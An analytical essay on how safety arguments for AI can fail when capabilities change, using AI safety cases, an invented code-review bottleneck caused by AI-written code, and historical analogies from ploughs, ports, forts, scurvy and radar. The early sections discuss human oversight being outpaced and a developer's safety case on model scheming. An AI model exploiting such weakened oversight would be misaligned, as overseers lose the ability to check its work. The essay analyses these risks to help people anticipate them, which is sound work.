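# Do AI safety arguments survive changes in capability?

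## What does it mean for a safety argument to depend on a passing condition?

A safety argument is a chain of reasons leading from evidence to the claim that some harm is unlikely. Developers and governments make such arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). For example, they argue that a model is not capable enough to cause a given harm, or that people check its work before it takes effect. Some safety arguments would hold however capable AI became. Others depend on facts that are true now partly because of what machines cannot yet do, and these arguments can fail as AI improves even if nobody made a mistake in them.

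Engineers write out their more serious safety arguments in full as safety cases, which set out the claims, evidence and assumptions for a named system and use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries, including cars and healthcare, have since done the same. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry limits the claim to safety "for a given application in a given operating environment". For example, a safety case showing that a footbridge can carry a crowd of 200 people does not show that it can carry a lorry.

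In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues applied the method to advanced AI and added a time limit. The developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe stays below a threshold, perhaps 0.1%, during a "deployment window", the period in which the system operates in its setting. Extending the window requires a new assessment, and auditors should revoke a certificate if new evidence undermines the case. Feakins and colleagues think this still focuses too much on the moment of release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is one step among many. A window also helps only if it ends before the surrounding facts change, and AI developers change those facts themselves. External reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case noted in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability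 Safety Case* (2026) that the developer is working to build many of the abilities that could undermine the case.

### Conditions and what keeps them true

A condition is a fact about the world that a safety argument depends on and that could have been different or could change. The parent's argument depends on the road being quiet. A driver is the underlying cause that keeps a condition true. The road is quiet because motorists from elsewhere do not know that it is a short cut. A capability transition is a change in what a technology can do that is large enough to alter a driver, as when navigation apps map every side street and start routing motorists past the house. The walk becomes more dangerous, even though the child still looks both ways and the town has not changed any rules.

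Some passing conditions involve a human bottleneck, a step that only people can do, so the number of people available limits how much can happen or how fast. For example, a pharmacy with one pharmacist can hand out only as many prescriptions as that pharmacist can check.

In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing a safety case as a diagram, an oval with the letter A marks an assumption, which is a fact that safety engineers take as given. The research institute fortiss, in its formal vocabulary for the notation, describes an assumption as "intentionally unsubstantiated". Writing the assumption down is useful, but a reader who is told only that a road is quiet can't guess when the quiet will end. The reader also needs to know what keeps the road quiet.

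In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) state four background assumptions behind Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and draw consequences from each. They define AGI as AI that matches the best 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. One assumption, "continuity", is that general capabilities will not leap far ahead while computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that holds, developers can test their methods on each generation of models and catch flaws as they appear. Another is that AI has "no human ceiling". People find it hard to supervise a system more capable than themselves, so the plan for sufficiently powerful systems uses AI to help with oversight and does not rely purely on human overseers. Shah, Irpan and colleagues expected that human overseers would stop being able to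 follow what they oversee, and they planned for that change.

### Weaker, gone or reversed

A capability transition can weaken the protection that a condition gives, remove it, or turn it round so that a feature which used to help now harms. A simple formula keeps the three outcomes apart:

y = b(T) · x

Here x is the amount of some feature, y is the safety outcome, and T is the state of technology. The factor b(T) is how much safety one unit of the feature adds at T.

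For example, a household might list its number in a public telephone directory. While each call costs money and takes a few minutes, most callers are neighbours, relatives and doctors, and the listing makes the household a little safer, so b is positive. As calls get cheaper, some swindlers start calling and b shrinks. At some price, the harm from swindlers cancels the help from neighbours, and b is zero. A reversal happens only when b becomes negative, as it does once a machine can dial thousands of numbers for almost nothing and the listing does more harm than good.

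What to do next depends on the sign of b. While b is small but positive, adding more of the feature still helps and can make up for the loss. When b is zero, adding more has no effect. When b is negative, adding more does harm, and the household should take its number out of the book.

Evidence gathered at one T shows b only at that T. A researcher who compared listed and unlisted households before automatic dialling would have measured only what a listing was worth then. A sample ten times as large would have made the estimate more precise, but it would still have included no machine-dialled calls.

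### A review queue, with invented numbers

Software teams usually have a colleague review a code change before it goes live. The firm and all the numbers in this example are invented.

The firm's five reviewers can read 50 changes a day, ten each, and its engineers write 40. Each change goes live after one day unless a reviewer objects. The managers tell customers that the product is safe because people read every change, and the logs confirm that reviewers read all 10,000 changes the engineers wrote in a year of 250 working days.

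Then the engineers start using an AI tool and write 400 changes a day. The reviewers can still read at most 50, so at least 350 go live unread each day, even though the firm hasn't changed its rules or lost any reviewers.

In the formula, x is the number of reviewers and y is the number of readings available per change. Each reviewer can do ten readings a day, so b is ten divided by the number of changes produced that day.

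| | Before the AI tool | After the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Changes written per day | 40 | 400 |
| b, readings per change from one reviewer | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| x, reviewers | 5 | 5 |
| y, readings available per change | 1.25 | 0.125 |

The managers' claim needs y to be at least 1. When y was 1.25, there was some slack, and nobody had reason to watch it. Now y is 0.125. This is a weakening because b is still positive, and with 40 reviewers the firm could once again read everything.

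The harm grows faster than the output. Suppose one change in 100 contains a serious fault, reviewers catch 80% of the serious faults in the changes they read, and they pick changes at random when they can't read them all. Before the tool, reviewers missed an average of 0.08 serious faults per working day. Afterwards they miss 3.6 per day, which is 45 times as many. The larger volume accounts for a factor of 10, and the remaining factor of 4.5 comes from reviewers reading a smaller share of the changes.

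The condition in this story was that engineers wrote no more than reviewers could read. It held because writing code by hand was slow. This human bottleneck protected the firm, though nobody had intended it to, and it would not have appeared on a list of the firm's safeguards.

Requiring reviewers to read every change before it goes live would not have saved the argument. The queue would grow by 350 changes a day and reach 7,000 after 20 working days, which is 140 days of reading. Reviewers could keep up by spending an eighth of the time on each change, and the logs would still show a signature on every one.

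Real software teams have met a milder version of this. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced an automated code reviewer in March 2026. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that the company's code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year, that review had become a bottleneck, and that many changes were only skimmed. By the second quarter, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company cautions that lines of code overstate the productivity gain, but somebody still has to read those lines, even if they aren't worth much.

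Outside the company, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share fell from about half to below 30%, or to about 40% when measured in a fixed set of active projects. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines roughly halved for ordinary contributors, even where the researchers detected no AI use. Comments are only a proxy for attention, but the drop is consistent with reviewers still opening most changes and looking less closely at each.

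Individual reviewers also seem to become more lenient over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code changes over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewing became habitual as workloads grew. They had no direct measure of code quality, so they cannot rule out that approvals rose because the code improved.

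*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 AI-written changes on the code-hosting site GitHub. But in projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, 29% of the AI-written changes had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. Much of the 61% figure therefore reflects which projects use AI agents, and some changes may have been reviewed without a record.

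*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Harjot Gill, whose company sells AI code review and sponsored the survey, told Kerner that managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code "because engineering time was expensive. That gate is gone".

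It is much less clear whether human review now makes products less safe, rather than just helping less than it did. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should do all the checking because compulsory human review of AI-written code creates "the appearance of assurance". If managers cut back on testing because a person had signed off, and that person had only skimmed the code, the product could be less safe than if nobody had signed. None of these studies measured that effect. Bodkin and colleagues reject handing all review to AI agents, arguing that AI review cannot replace people who understand the code unless there is proof that it is adequate.

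### Contingent, false and robust

The invented firm's claim that people read every change depended on a passing condition. It was true when the managers relied on it because changes were slow to write. Suppose the managers had also claimed that reviewers catch every serious fault. That claim would have been false from the start, since reviewers missed one in five. A careful audit in the first year would have found that error but passed the claim about reading, because the logs were correct. An auditor would have had to ask why the reviewers could keep up to find the weakness in that claim.

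A robust condition holds at any level of capability. For example, a change that never goes live cannot crash the live service, however fast or clever its author. Conditions that people can use in practice tend to be robust only over some range of capability. If the firm's server accepted no more than 50 changes a day, reviewers would have 50 to check whether engineers wrote 400 or 4,000. That cap would hold at any speed of writing, but not against a system able to break into the server. Some open-source projects limit changes in a similar way. *the final bottleneck*, a developer's blog post from February 2026, gives the example of Pi, a project that automatically closes proposed changes from people who are not yet trusted.

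Safety arguments for AI have the same limit. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments on practicality, strength and "scalability", meaning how far each would still apply to very powerful AI, and none got full marks on all three. Shah and colleagues say their approach need not be robust to arbitrarily capable systems. They plan for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and leave the rest for later.

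Alarming arguments can also depend on passing conditions. The warning that unread code must pile up as AI writes more of it assumes that only people can review code well. But at Anthropic, the share of code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using AI reviewers.

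## How have new technologies reversed the value of places?

Economists have measured what happened to farmland and harbours when ploughs and ships changed. These cases fit the formula y = b(T) · x unusually well because the clay in a field or the natural depth of a harbour (x) stays nearly the same for centuries. The outcome y is prosperity, which researchers mostly measure by counting people, towns or ships. If clay regions begin to outgrow sandy ones soon after a new plough arrives, the plough has probably changed b, the benefit of each unit of clay.

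### Clay soil and the heavy plough

For most of the first millennium, European farmers used the ard, or scratch plough, a symmetrical tool that breaks up the surface without turning the soil over. It suited the light, dry soils around the Mediterranean, where a farmer's main problem is keeping moisture in the ground. Northern Europe has a lot of clay, which is fertile but holds water and is hard to work with an ard. In a damp climate, an ard also doesn't damage weed roots enough. Farmers in the north therefore settled mostly on the lighter soils.

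*The Heavy Plough and the Agricultural Revolution in Medieval Europe* (Andersen, Jensen and Skovsgaard, 2013) describes the plough's three working parts. A coulter cuts the soil vertically, an asymmetrical share cuts it horizontally, and a mouldboard turns the strip to one side. Turning the soil buries weeds, mixes in manure and brings up nutrients that water has carried down. It also heaps the earth into long ridges with furrows between them. The furrows drain the field, so crops grow on the ridges even in a very wet year. One pass is enough, whereas farmers with ards had to plough each field a second time crosswise.

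With the heavy plough, farmers could drain and weed clay soil and benefit from its fertility. The plough helped much less on sandy soil, and may even have ruined some of it over time.

The historian Lynn White argued in 1962 that the heavy plough drove the growth of population and towns in northern Europe. Andersen and his co-authors tested this using difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. If clay regions grow by 30% and sandy regions by 20% over the same period, the estimated effect of clay is ten percentage points, assuming both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. They applied the method to 269 European regions from AD 500 to 1300, stopping before the Black Death. For each region, x was the share of land with clay-rich soil good enough for wheat.

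They assumed that the plough became common around AD 1000. The earliest ridges that archaeologists have dated come from around then, and the Old Norse word for plough does not appear before it. Because the date is uncertain, they also estimated the effect of clay separately for each century. The table converts those estimates into the percentage change since AD 500 in the population density of a region made up entirely of fertile clay, relative to a region with none.

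| Year (AD) | Density of the all-clay region relative to the other, change since AD 500 |
|---|---|
| 600 | −14% |
| 700 | −20% |
| 800 | −1% |
| 900 | +26% |
| 1000 | +44% |
| 1100 | +47% |
| 1200 | +55% |
| 1300 | +58% |

Clay regions fell behind at first and then pulled ahead. The rise had begun by 900, which is a little early for a plough that became common around 1000, though some areas may have adopted it sooner. Population figures for these centuries are partly guesswork. The population result also weakens statistically when Andersen and colleagues account for similarities between neighbouring regions. Their other measure, cities per square kilometre, shows a similar rise one or two centuries later, and that adjustment weakens it less.

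They also checked whether any good farmland would have produced the same pattern. They used land suited to potatoes because Europeans had no potatoes until they reached the Americas. Such land had no significant effect on either measure between 500 and 1300.

The direction of the plough's effect is more certain than its size. In the 2013 draft, the plough accounts for 14.3% of the growth in the number of European cities per square kilometre between 900 and 1300, and 7.7% of the growth in population density. The researchers had better data for Denmark, with a detailed soil map and founding dates for 63 medieval towns to the nearest 25 years. Across 25 Danish counties, they attributed 70.6% of urbanization to the plough. Skovsgaard (2015), summarizing a later version in a piece also called *The Heavy Plough and the Agricultural Revolution in Medieval Europe*, attributed to it over 40% of new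 Danish towns and over 15% of new European cities between 1000 and 1300. The published article, *The heavy plow and the agricultural revolution in Medieval Europe* (2016), keeps the main conclusion for both Denmark and Europe.

It is harder to say whether clay's effect reversed from harmful to helpful. Difference-in-differences removes everything that stays constant in a region, including any effect clay already had in AD 500. It can therefore show that clay's effect, b, rose, but not whether it started below zero or at zero. The way the ard worked suggests that clay was a handicap for any farmer who had to plough it. Andersen and colleagues conclude only that clay "conferred no advantages" before the heavy plough.

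### Deep harbours and container ships

Before shipping containers, dockworkers moved cargo piece by piece, and a ship could spend weeks in port. In 1956, the American trucking entrepreneur Malcolm McLean sent 58 truck trailers by ship from Newark to Houston, the first container voyage. Ports later adopted boxes of standard sizes, which cranes could lift straight from a ship onto a train or lorry. Faster loading made larger ships worth building, and larger ships sit deeper in the water. Dredging a shallow harbour is expensive, so ports with naturally deep water had an early advantage.

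Port authorities may have built container terminals where they already expected growth, so comparing places near container ports with places far from them would not show the effect of containers. Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua (2018), in *The Local Impact of Containerization*, therefore used harbour depth in 1953 as an instrumental variable, which is something that influences who gets a treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. They reasoned that depth beyond 30 feet made a port cheaper to convert to containers but had been of little use before containers.

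Writers of the time support the second half of that reasoning. A 1938 study of ports described a 30-foot channel as the minimum standard for modern ships and called it doubtful that many ports would pay for more. F. W. Morgan wrote in 1952 that the ability to berth the largest ships was a great asset in wartime but only a slight indication of a port's normal importance. That was a fair description of shipping at the time, four years before the first container voyage.

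Population records are consistent with Morgan's account. After allowing for region and distance from the coast, Brooks and colleagues found that American counties near very deep ports grew no faster than other counties between 1910 and 1950. Between 1950 and 2010, counties within 100 km of a container port grew by about an additional 70% compared with counties more than 300 km from one. The extra growth was about 34% at 100 to 200 km and 22% at 200 to 300 km.

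Ports on the Great Lakes adopted containers even though none had been very deep, so harbour depth did not determine which places there got terminals. If depth had helped counties grow for some reason unrelated to containers, the effect should still have appeared around the lakes, but it did not. The method cannot separate new growth from people moving in from elsewhere, although Brooks and colleagues think the gains are too large to be relocation alone.

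Containers raised the value of extreme harbour depth from almost nothing, which is not a reversal. The old ports' locations in the middle of cities come closer to a reversal. When dockworkers unloaded ships by hand, ports needed many workers and only a moderate amount of land. A container terminal needs far fewer workers per tonne but much more land for cranes and stacked boxes, and land is expensive in a city centre. Manhattan was the largest port in the world in 1956 and no longer exists as a freight port. Of the ten largest American ports today, only Norfolk and Los Angeles were among the top ten in 1955. The population gains also went mainly to counties that had been thinly populated.

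Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *All aboard*, studied port cities around the world and reached a different conclusion about population. They used seabed data to measure natural depth, excluding depth from dredging. Shipping boomed in the cities with deep water, though less so where geography left little room to build. But the extra shipping did not measurably increase the average city's population.

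They attribute this to two effects that cancelled out. Cheaper shipping made a port city more attractive, but the port took up land and brought noise and pollution. The ports of Antwerp and Rotterdam occupy more than 30% of their metropolitan areas, and shipping causes over half of Hong Kong's sulphur dioxide emissions. After accounting for such drawbacks, Ducruet and colleagues estimate that containers raised world welfare by 3.4%.

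The two studies may differ partly because Brooks and colleagues counted people across a wide area around each port. A port could attract people to the surrounding region while driving others out of the port city itself. That would fit the large gains in thinly populated counties, but it may not be the whole explanation, because Brooks and colleagues still found extra growth in cities within 200 km of a container port when they repeated their analysis on 1,051 cities worldwide. Both teams found that containers made deep water valuable to shipping, but they disagree about whether residents benefited too, so b can rise for one outcome and stay near zero for another.

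### A coastline that changed

*A Perfect Storm* (Vedel, 2024) studies a case where the geography changed, rather than the technology as in the plough and container cases. On the night of 3 February 1825, a storm broke through the Agger Isthmus, a narrow strip of land in north-western Denmark, and connected the western end of a long inlet called the Limfjord to the North Sea. Until then, ships from the western towns had to sail east and leave through Aalborg, whose merchants controlled the region's trade.

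The new channel became navigable in 1834. Nineteen ships used it in 1835 and nearly 2,000 in 1855. Using data on 1,589 Danish parishes, Vedel compared those on the western Limfjord with others and found that the breach raised the western parishes' population by 27.0% within a generation. Most of the increase came from families having more surviving children, not from people moving in. Denmark's technology also changed during these years, but the change reached the comparison parishes too, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

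At first, changes in the water's saltiness drove fish into narrow rivers, where people caught them easily, and catches were high from 1825 to 1828. Catches then collapsed, several species almost disappeared, and people went hungry for years until fishermen adapted to North Sea conditions. Anyone judging the breach in the early 1830s could reasonably have called it a disaster.

An earlier channel in the same place had silted up between 1086 and 1208. Archaeologists have found fewer coins and buildings from the period after it closed, which suggests that the region declined. Access to the sea therefore helped the western Limfjord in both the Middle Ages and the nineteenth century, despite seven centuries of change in ships, farming and government. In the formula, b kept the same sign. Some features of a place stay valuable through large changes in technology, even if the amount of benefit varies.

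Aalborg shows how a place can lose an advantage even if nothing about the place changes. By 1672 it was the largest Danish market town after Copenhagen, partly because it controlled the only way out of the fjord. The fjord had no other exit because a strip of land separated its other end from the sea. Even a careful survey of Aalborg's own harbour would not have revealed this dependence.

### Towns that outlasted their advantage

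Places can also keep their size after their original advantage has gone. A portage is a place where travellers carry boats and cargo overland around an obstacle such as a waterfall. Towns grew up at many North American portages because traders had to stop there. These obstacles stopped mattering once people moved goods by other means, but the economists Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin showed in 2012 that the old portage sites remained urban centres. Vedel considers this a convincing case of path dependence, in which past events keep shaping a place after their original cause has ended.

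The formula needs another term to describe such a town:

y = b(T) · x + h

Here h is the value of everything people have built up in the place, including its houses, roads, shops and business connections. At a former portage, b has fallen to about zero, but h is large. You could not tell from the town's size alone that the rapids had stopped contributing to it.

Some of h is sunk investment, money that people have already spent and cannot recover by leaving. British cotton mills first grew up where rivers could drive their machinery, and many stayed there after steam engines replaced water wheels. They stayed partly because steam-powered mills also need water, as Vedel notes, and partly because the owners had already paid for the buildings and the surrounding roads and services were in place.

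An invented example shows how the cost of rebuilding can hide a change in which site is better. Suppose a mill owner would save £20 a year by moving to a coalfield, but a new mill costs £1,000. At 5% interest, that money costs £50 a year, so the owner stays by the river. Someone building their first mill would choose the coalfield, and so would the owner if the old mill burned down. The locations of new mills would therefore reveal the change much sooner than a count of working mills, which would stay the same for years after the riverside became the worse site.

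Unlike a mill, which eventually wears out, a town may last indefinitely. Shopkeepers come to a former portage because customers live there, and the customers stay partly because of the shops, so each generation has a reason to rebuild in the same spot. In that case, the town keeps its size because people now have other good reasons to live there, not because it is slow to adjust to the loss of river trade.

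Cities that recovered from wartime bombing show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their long-run growth after 1945, and researchers found a similar pattern in bombed German cities. Vedel suggests that the sites may still have had the natural advantages that first attracted people, or that people may have come back because the cities had been there before. A steady population therefore doesn't show whether b is as large as ever or has vanished.

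Prices can also be slow to reflect a change. According to *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First* (Bridgman, 2021), the cost of shipping goods to the United States did not fall when containers came into use. Ports handled far more cargo per worker, but market power in the ports kept most of the savings from reaching customers. Someone who followed only freight rates would have concluded that containers were making little difference, even though they were already shifting work from some ports to others.

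### From prosperity to safety

These cases don't show how often new technologies reverse the value of places. Researchers study the heavy plough and the shipping container because historians already suspected that both had large effects. A fair estimate would also have to count the many new tools that barely changed the value of land and harbours.

The researchers could also compare hundreds of regions with more or less clay, or thousands of counties nearer to or farther from deep water, and see the results decades or centuries later. A developer judging a safety argument to decide whether to release an AI system has to predict how well a condition will hold up before the change happens, often without a comparison group.

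Unlike a former portage town, a safeguard can also do harm by staying in place after it has stopped working, because people may keep relying on it and put off replacing it. A town that outlasted the river trade does its residents no such harm, because its shops and houses are still useful to them.

Finally, many safeguards face opponents who look for ways around them, whereas nobody was trying to make clay soil or shallow harbours worthless. Such opponents will adopt a new technology because it defeats the old protection, as the defenders of Fort Pulaski in Georgia found in 1862.

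## What happened when a protection outlived the conditions that made it work?

### Brick walls and rifled guns

Fort Pulaski, which Confederate troops held early in the American Civil War, stands on a marshy island at the mouth of the Savannah River. Its brick walls were 7.5 feet thick and backed by heavy piers, and the nearest firm ground for an enemy's guns was on Tybee Island, at least a mile away. The National Park Service's *Battle for Fort Pulaski* quotes General Totten, the chief engineer of the United States Army, as saying of the fort that "you might as well bombard the Rocky Mountains". It also quotes Robert E. Lee, who looked across at Tybee and told the fort's commander that the enemy "cannot breach your walls at that distance".

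Lee and Totten had good evidence. Quincy Gillmore, the Union engineer who took the fort, quoted a standard military manual in his 1865 report, printed in *Series I Volume VI* of the war's official records. According to the manual, guns could breach an exposed wall with certainty from 500 to 700 yards. An attacker in extreme need might try from as far as 1,000 yards, with many guns and four to seven days of firing. British gunners had often breached walls from 500 to 700 yards in the Peninsular War.

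Those gunners had smoothbore cannon, and the rule depended on attackers having nothing better. A round ball from a smooth barrel drifts off course and loses speed quickly. A rifled barrel has spiral grooves that spin a long projectile, so it flies point first, keeps more of its speed and lands closer to its target.

British and Prussian gunners had already fired rifled guns at brick. In a trial at Eastbourne, England, in August 1860, rifled guns opened a breach 24 feet wide in an old tower from 1,032 yards. The tower's wall was 7.5 feet thick at ground level, the same as Fort Pulaski's. Smoothbores firing at a similar tower from the same range failed. General Burgoyne, who reported on the trials, thought that rifled guns would have had little or no advantage at 500 or 600 yards. A comparison at that range, the usual siege distance, might therefore not have shown the change.

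A month later, the Prussian army demolished old fortifications at Jülich (Gillmore's "Juliers"). Gillmore recounted that four rifled guns, firing from only 96 yards, made a breach 46 feet wide in a wall 12 feet thick. In the longest-range trial, at 640 yards, lighter guns breached a 3-foot wall that the gunners could not see. These trials showed that rifled shells could wreck thick masonry, but not whether they could do so from a mile away. The National Park Service's *The Breeched Corner* is wrong to say that nobody had tried rifled guns on solid brick before 1862.

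American evidence was mixed. In *Col. Harvey Brown to Gen. Lorenzo Thomas, November 25, 1861*, the Union commander of Fort Pickens in Florida described a recent two-day bombardment and concluded that the best guns could not seriously damage brick from 2,000 to 3,000 yards, "unless probably by rifled guns". But he warned against relying on the James projectile, a type of rifled shot, for accuracy or range.

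Gillmore proposed a bombardment with mortars and rifled guns a week later. His commander, General Thomas Sherman, approved the plan but had doubts about the rifled guns "until their effect has been more fully tested", according to his endorsement in *Series I Volume VI*. Sherman was relying on heavy mortars. Gillmore also had high hopes for the mortars and estimated that five-eighths of their shells would land inside the fort, but fewer than one in ten did.

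The Union batteries opened fire on 10 April 1862 with 36 guns, ten of them rifled. Gillmore later measured how far each kind of solid shot had gone into the brick.

| Gun | Distance (yards) | Shot (lb) | Powder (lb) | Depth (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 42-pounder, rifled | 1,650 | 84 | 8 | 26 |
| Old 32-pounder, rifled | 1,650 | 64 | 6 | 20 |
| Parrott, rifled | 1,670 | 30 | 3.5 | 18 |
| 10-inch columbiad, smoothbore | 1,740 | 128 | 20 | 13 |
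| 8-inch columbiad, smoothbore | 1,740 | 68 | 10 | 11 |

The Parrott's 30-pound shot needed about a sixth of the powder used for a ball four times as heavy, and it went deeper. Three rifled guns firing the James shot that Brown distrusted made most of the breach. After about 30 hours, shells were passing through the hole towards a magazine holding 40,000 pounds of gunpowder, and the commander surrendered. Gillmore concluded that the safe distance for exposed brick had to at least triple.

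Union forces had cut the fort off in February, and its food would have run out by about September. Rifled guns therefore made it fall several months sooner. Before the siege, the Confederates had also abandoned Tybee Island, the only place from which Union guns could have breached the wall. Giving up the island seemed to carry little risk as long as guns there could not breach the wall.

### Lemons, limes and steamships

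Scurvy, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin C, killed huge numbers of sailors on long voyages. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to all its crews in 1795. Chick reports in *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* that the Navy's hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two from 1806 to 1810. Naval doctors reasonably concluded that a ship with a daily ration of "lime juice" was safe.

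Sailors called the juice of both lemons and limes "lime juice". Around 1860, the Admiralty switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. Limes were cheaper, and the naval physician James Lind had suggested that lemons worked because they were acidic, as the BBC's *James Lind* explains. The protection against scurvy depended on a substance not yet identified. Chick and Smith (1918), in *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons*, found that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice and that preserved lime juice was useless. A ration four times as large could have made up for the weakness of fresh lime juice, but a larger ration of preserved juice would not have helped.

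The navy didn't notice the failure, partly because it needed the juice less by then. Scurvy can take four to eight months to appear, and a steamship on an ordinary route would reach a port with fresh food well before that. Steam power hid the failure without causing it. Crews stayed healthy because their voyages were short, but their health seemed to confirm that lime juice worked.

Men on polar expeditions still went without fresh food for long enough to get scurvy. In 1850, HMS *Investigator* sailed for the Arctic with lemon juice, and its crew stayed free of the disease for more than two years. *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy*, a notice from 1859, attributed this to measures such as dry decks, daily sea-bathing and keeping the men cheerful. In 1875, George Nares led the *Alert* and the *Discovery* north with lime juice, and their crews suffered badly from scurvy by the end of the first winter.

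An Admiralty committee blamed Nares for leaving lime juice out of the sledging parties' provisions, as an MP's question in Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, shows. But the men fell ill early in the spring sledging. Scurvy develops slowly, so they had probably been short of vitamin C since the winter, when they were drinking the juice every day on board. The lime juice had failed to protect them, and the committee took this as proof that they needed more of it.

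Doctors who lost faith in lime juice then overcorrected. On an expedition to Franz Josef Land in 1894–97, a party that ate fresh bear meat without lime juice stayed healthy, while men on the ship who took the juice with tinned and salted meat developed scurvy. These observations were sound, since fresh meat contains some vitamin C, but many doctors inferred from them that tainted meat caused the disease. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), a medical editorial, leaned towards that theory and asked whether lime juice was a mere fetish. Captain Scott's Antarctic expeditions of 1901 and 1910 planned their food around the tainted-meat theory, and Chick had little doubt that Scott and his companions had scurvy when they died.

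Two discoveries solved the puzzle. In 1907, Norwegian researchers found that guinea pigs get scurvy, which gave scientists a way to measure a juice's strength directly. Then a search of Admiralty records, published in 1918 and 1919, revealed the change of fruit. The original protection, lemon juice, had never stopped working. In 1930–31 the explorer Augustine Courtauld spent seven months in Greenland with a daily spoonful of concentrated lemon juice as his only source of vitamin C, and stayed in perfect health.

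### Nitrate and the blockade of Germany

The explosives of the First World War required nitric acid, which manufacturers made mostly from sodium nitrate, a fertiliser mined in northern Chile. Germany was the largest importer, and Britain's navy could stop the ships, so a blockade should soon have left the German army without shells.

That argument needed Germany to have no other large source of nitrate. Air is almost four-fifths nitrogen, but the two atoms in each nitrogen molecule hold together so tightly that chemists had long struggled to make anything from it cheaply. In 1909, the German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a way to combine nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure to make ammonia:

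N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF turned this into an industrial process, and their plant at Oppau began production in September 1913. Chemists already knew how to convert ammonia into nitric acid.

None of this was secret. The British chemist William Crookes had warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat unless chemists learned to take nitrogen from the air, and a Norwegian company had been doing so with electric arcs since 1905. But a list of Germany's arms factories would not have included Oppau, because it made fertiliser.

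The blockade came close to working. German commanders had planned for a short war, and by the autumn of 1914 they were running low on shells and nitrate. They got through the winter with the help of stocks captured at Antwerp, ammonia from coke ovens, and cyanamide, another nitrogen compound, which German factories made from air. In 1915 BASF began converting ammonia into nitrate on a large scale, and Germany fought on until November 1918.

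The blockade still left many German civilians hungry, because it kept out food and fertiliser and the army took nitrogen that farmers needed. Synthetic ammonia had only stopped it from causing a shortage of explosives. Britain and its allies still shipped their nitrate from Chile, through waters where German submarines were sinking merchant ships. The world's dependence on Chilean nitrate had favoured the side with the stronger navy at the start of the war, but by 1917 it had become a weakness for that side.

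### The bomber and radar

Alarming arguments can also outlive the conditions they depend on. On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then serving in Britain's coalition government, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He argued that if bombers flew at 20,000 feet or higher, fighter pilots protecting a single town would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air, perhaps full of cloud. He concluded that the only defence was to bomb the enemy harder.

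His reasoning assumed that defenders would have to find bombers by eye and ear. If listeners on the ground can hear a bomber 20 miles away and it flies at 200 miles per hour, it arrives in six minutes, too soon for fighters that need ten minutes to climb to its height. Detecting it at 80 miles would give the defenders 24 minutes.

Evidence that they might do so already existed when Baldwin spoke. In June 1932, British Post Office engineers studying interference had reported that passing aircraft disturbed radio reception. Early in 1935 the Air Ministry asked the radio scientist Robert Watson-Watt whether a beam of radio waves could disable an aircraft. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it could not, but he remembered the Post Office report and worked out that an aircraft should reflect enough radio energy to reveal its position. They tested the idea on a bomber near Daventry that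 February. By the time war broke out in 1939, a chain of radar stations covered Britain's eastern and southern approaches.

In the summer of 1940, controllers used radar to send fighters towards German formations instead of keeping them on constant patrol. Many bombers still got through. But a bomber force has to fly repeatedly, and one that loses 5% of its aircraft on every raid, without replacements, has lost 64% of them after 20 raids. So Baldwin's sentence could be true of almost every raid even though he was wrong to conclude that no direct defence was worth much.

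Radar mostly strengthened a protection, by making each fighter squadron more useful. But it also reversed the effect of height on detection. Bombers had been harder to see and hear when they flew high. With radar, pilots who wanted to avoid detection had to fly low, because radio waves travel in nearly straight lines and a high aircraft comes above a radar station's horizon much sooner than a low one.

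Baldwin's warning was more accurate at night. Early radar could not guide fighters close enough to find bombers in the dark, and the night raids of 1940–41 killed tens of thousands of British civilians. Nuclear weapons later strengthened his argument, because a defence that shoots down 5% of the bombers is little use if one aircraft can destroy a city.

### Evidence from elsewhere

In each case, somebody had relevant evidence well before the people relying on the argument changed their minds. The evidence came from a tower in Sussex, a fertiliser works, the Admiralty's purchasing records and a complaint about radio reception. Even a careful inspection of Fort Pulaski or Aalborg's harbour would not have revealed the danger.

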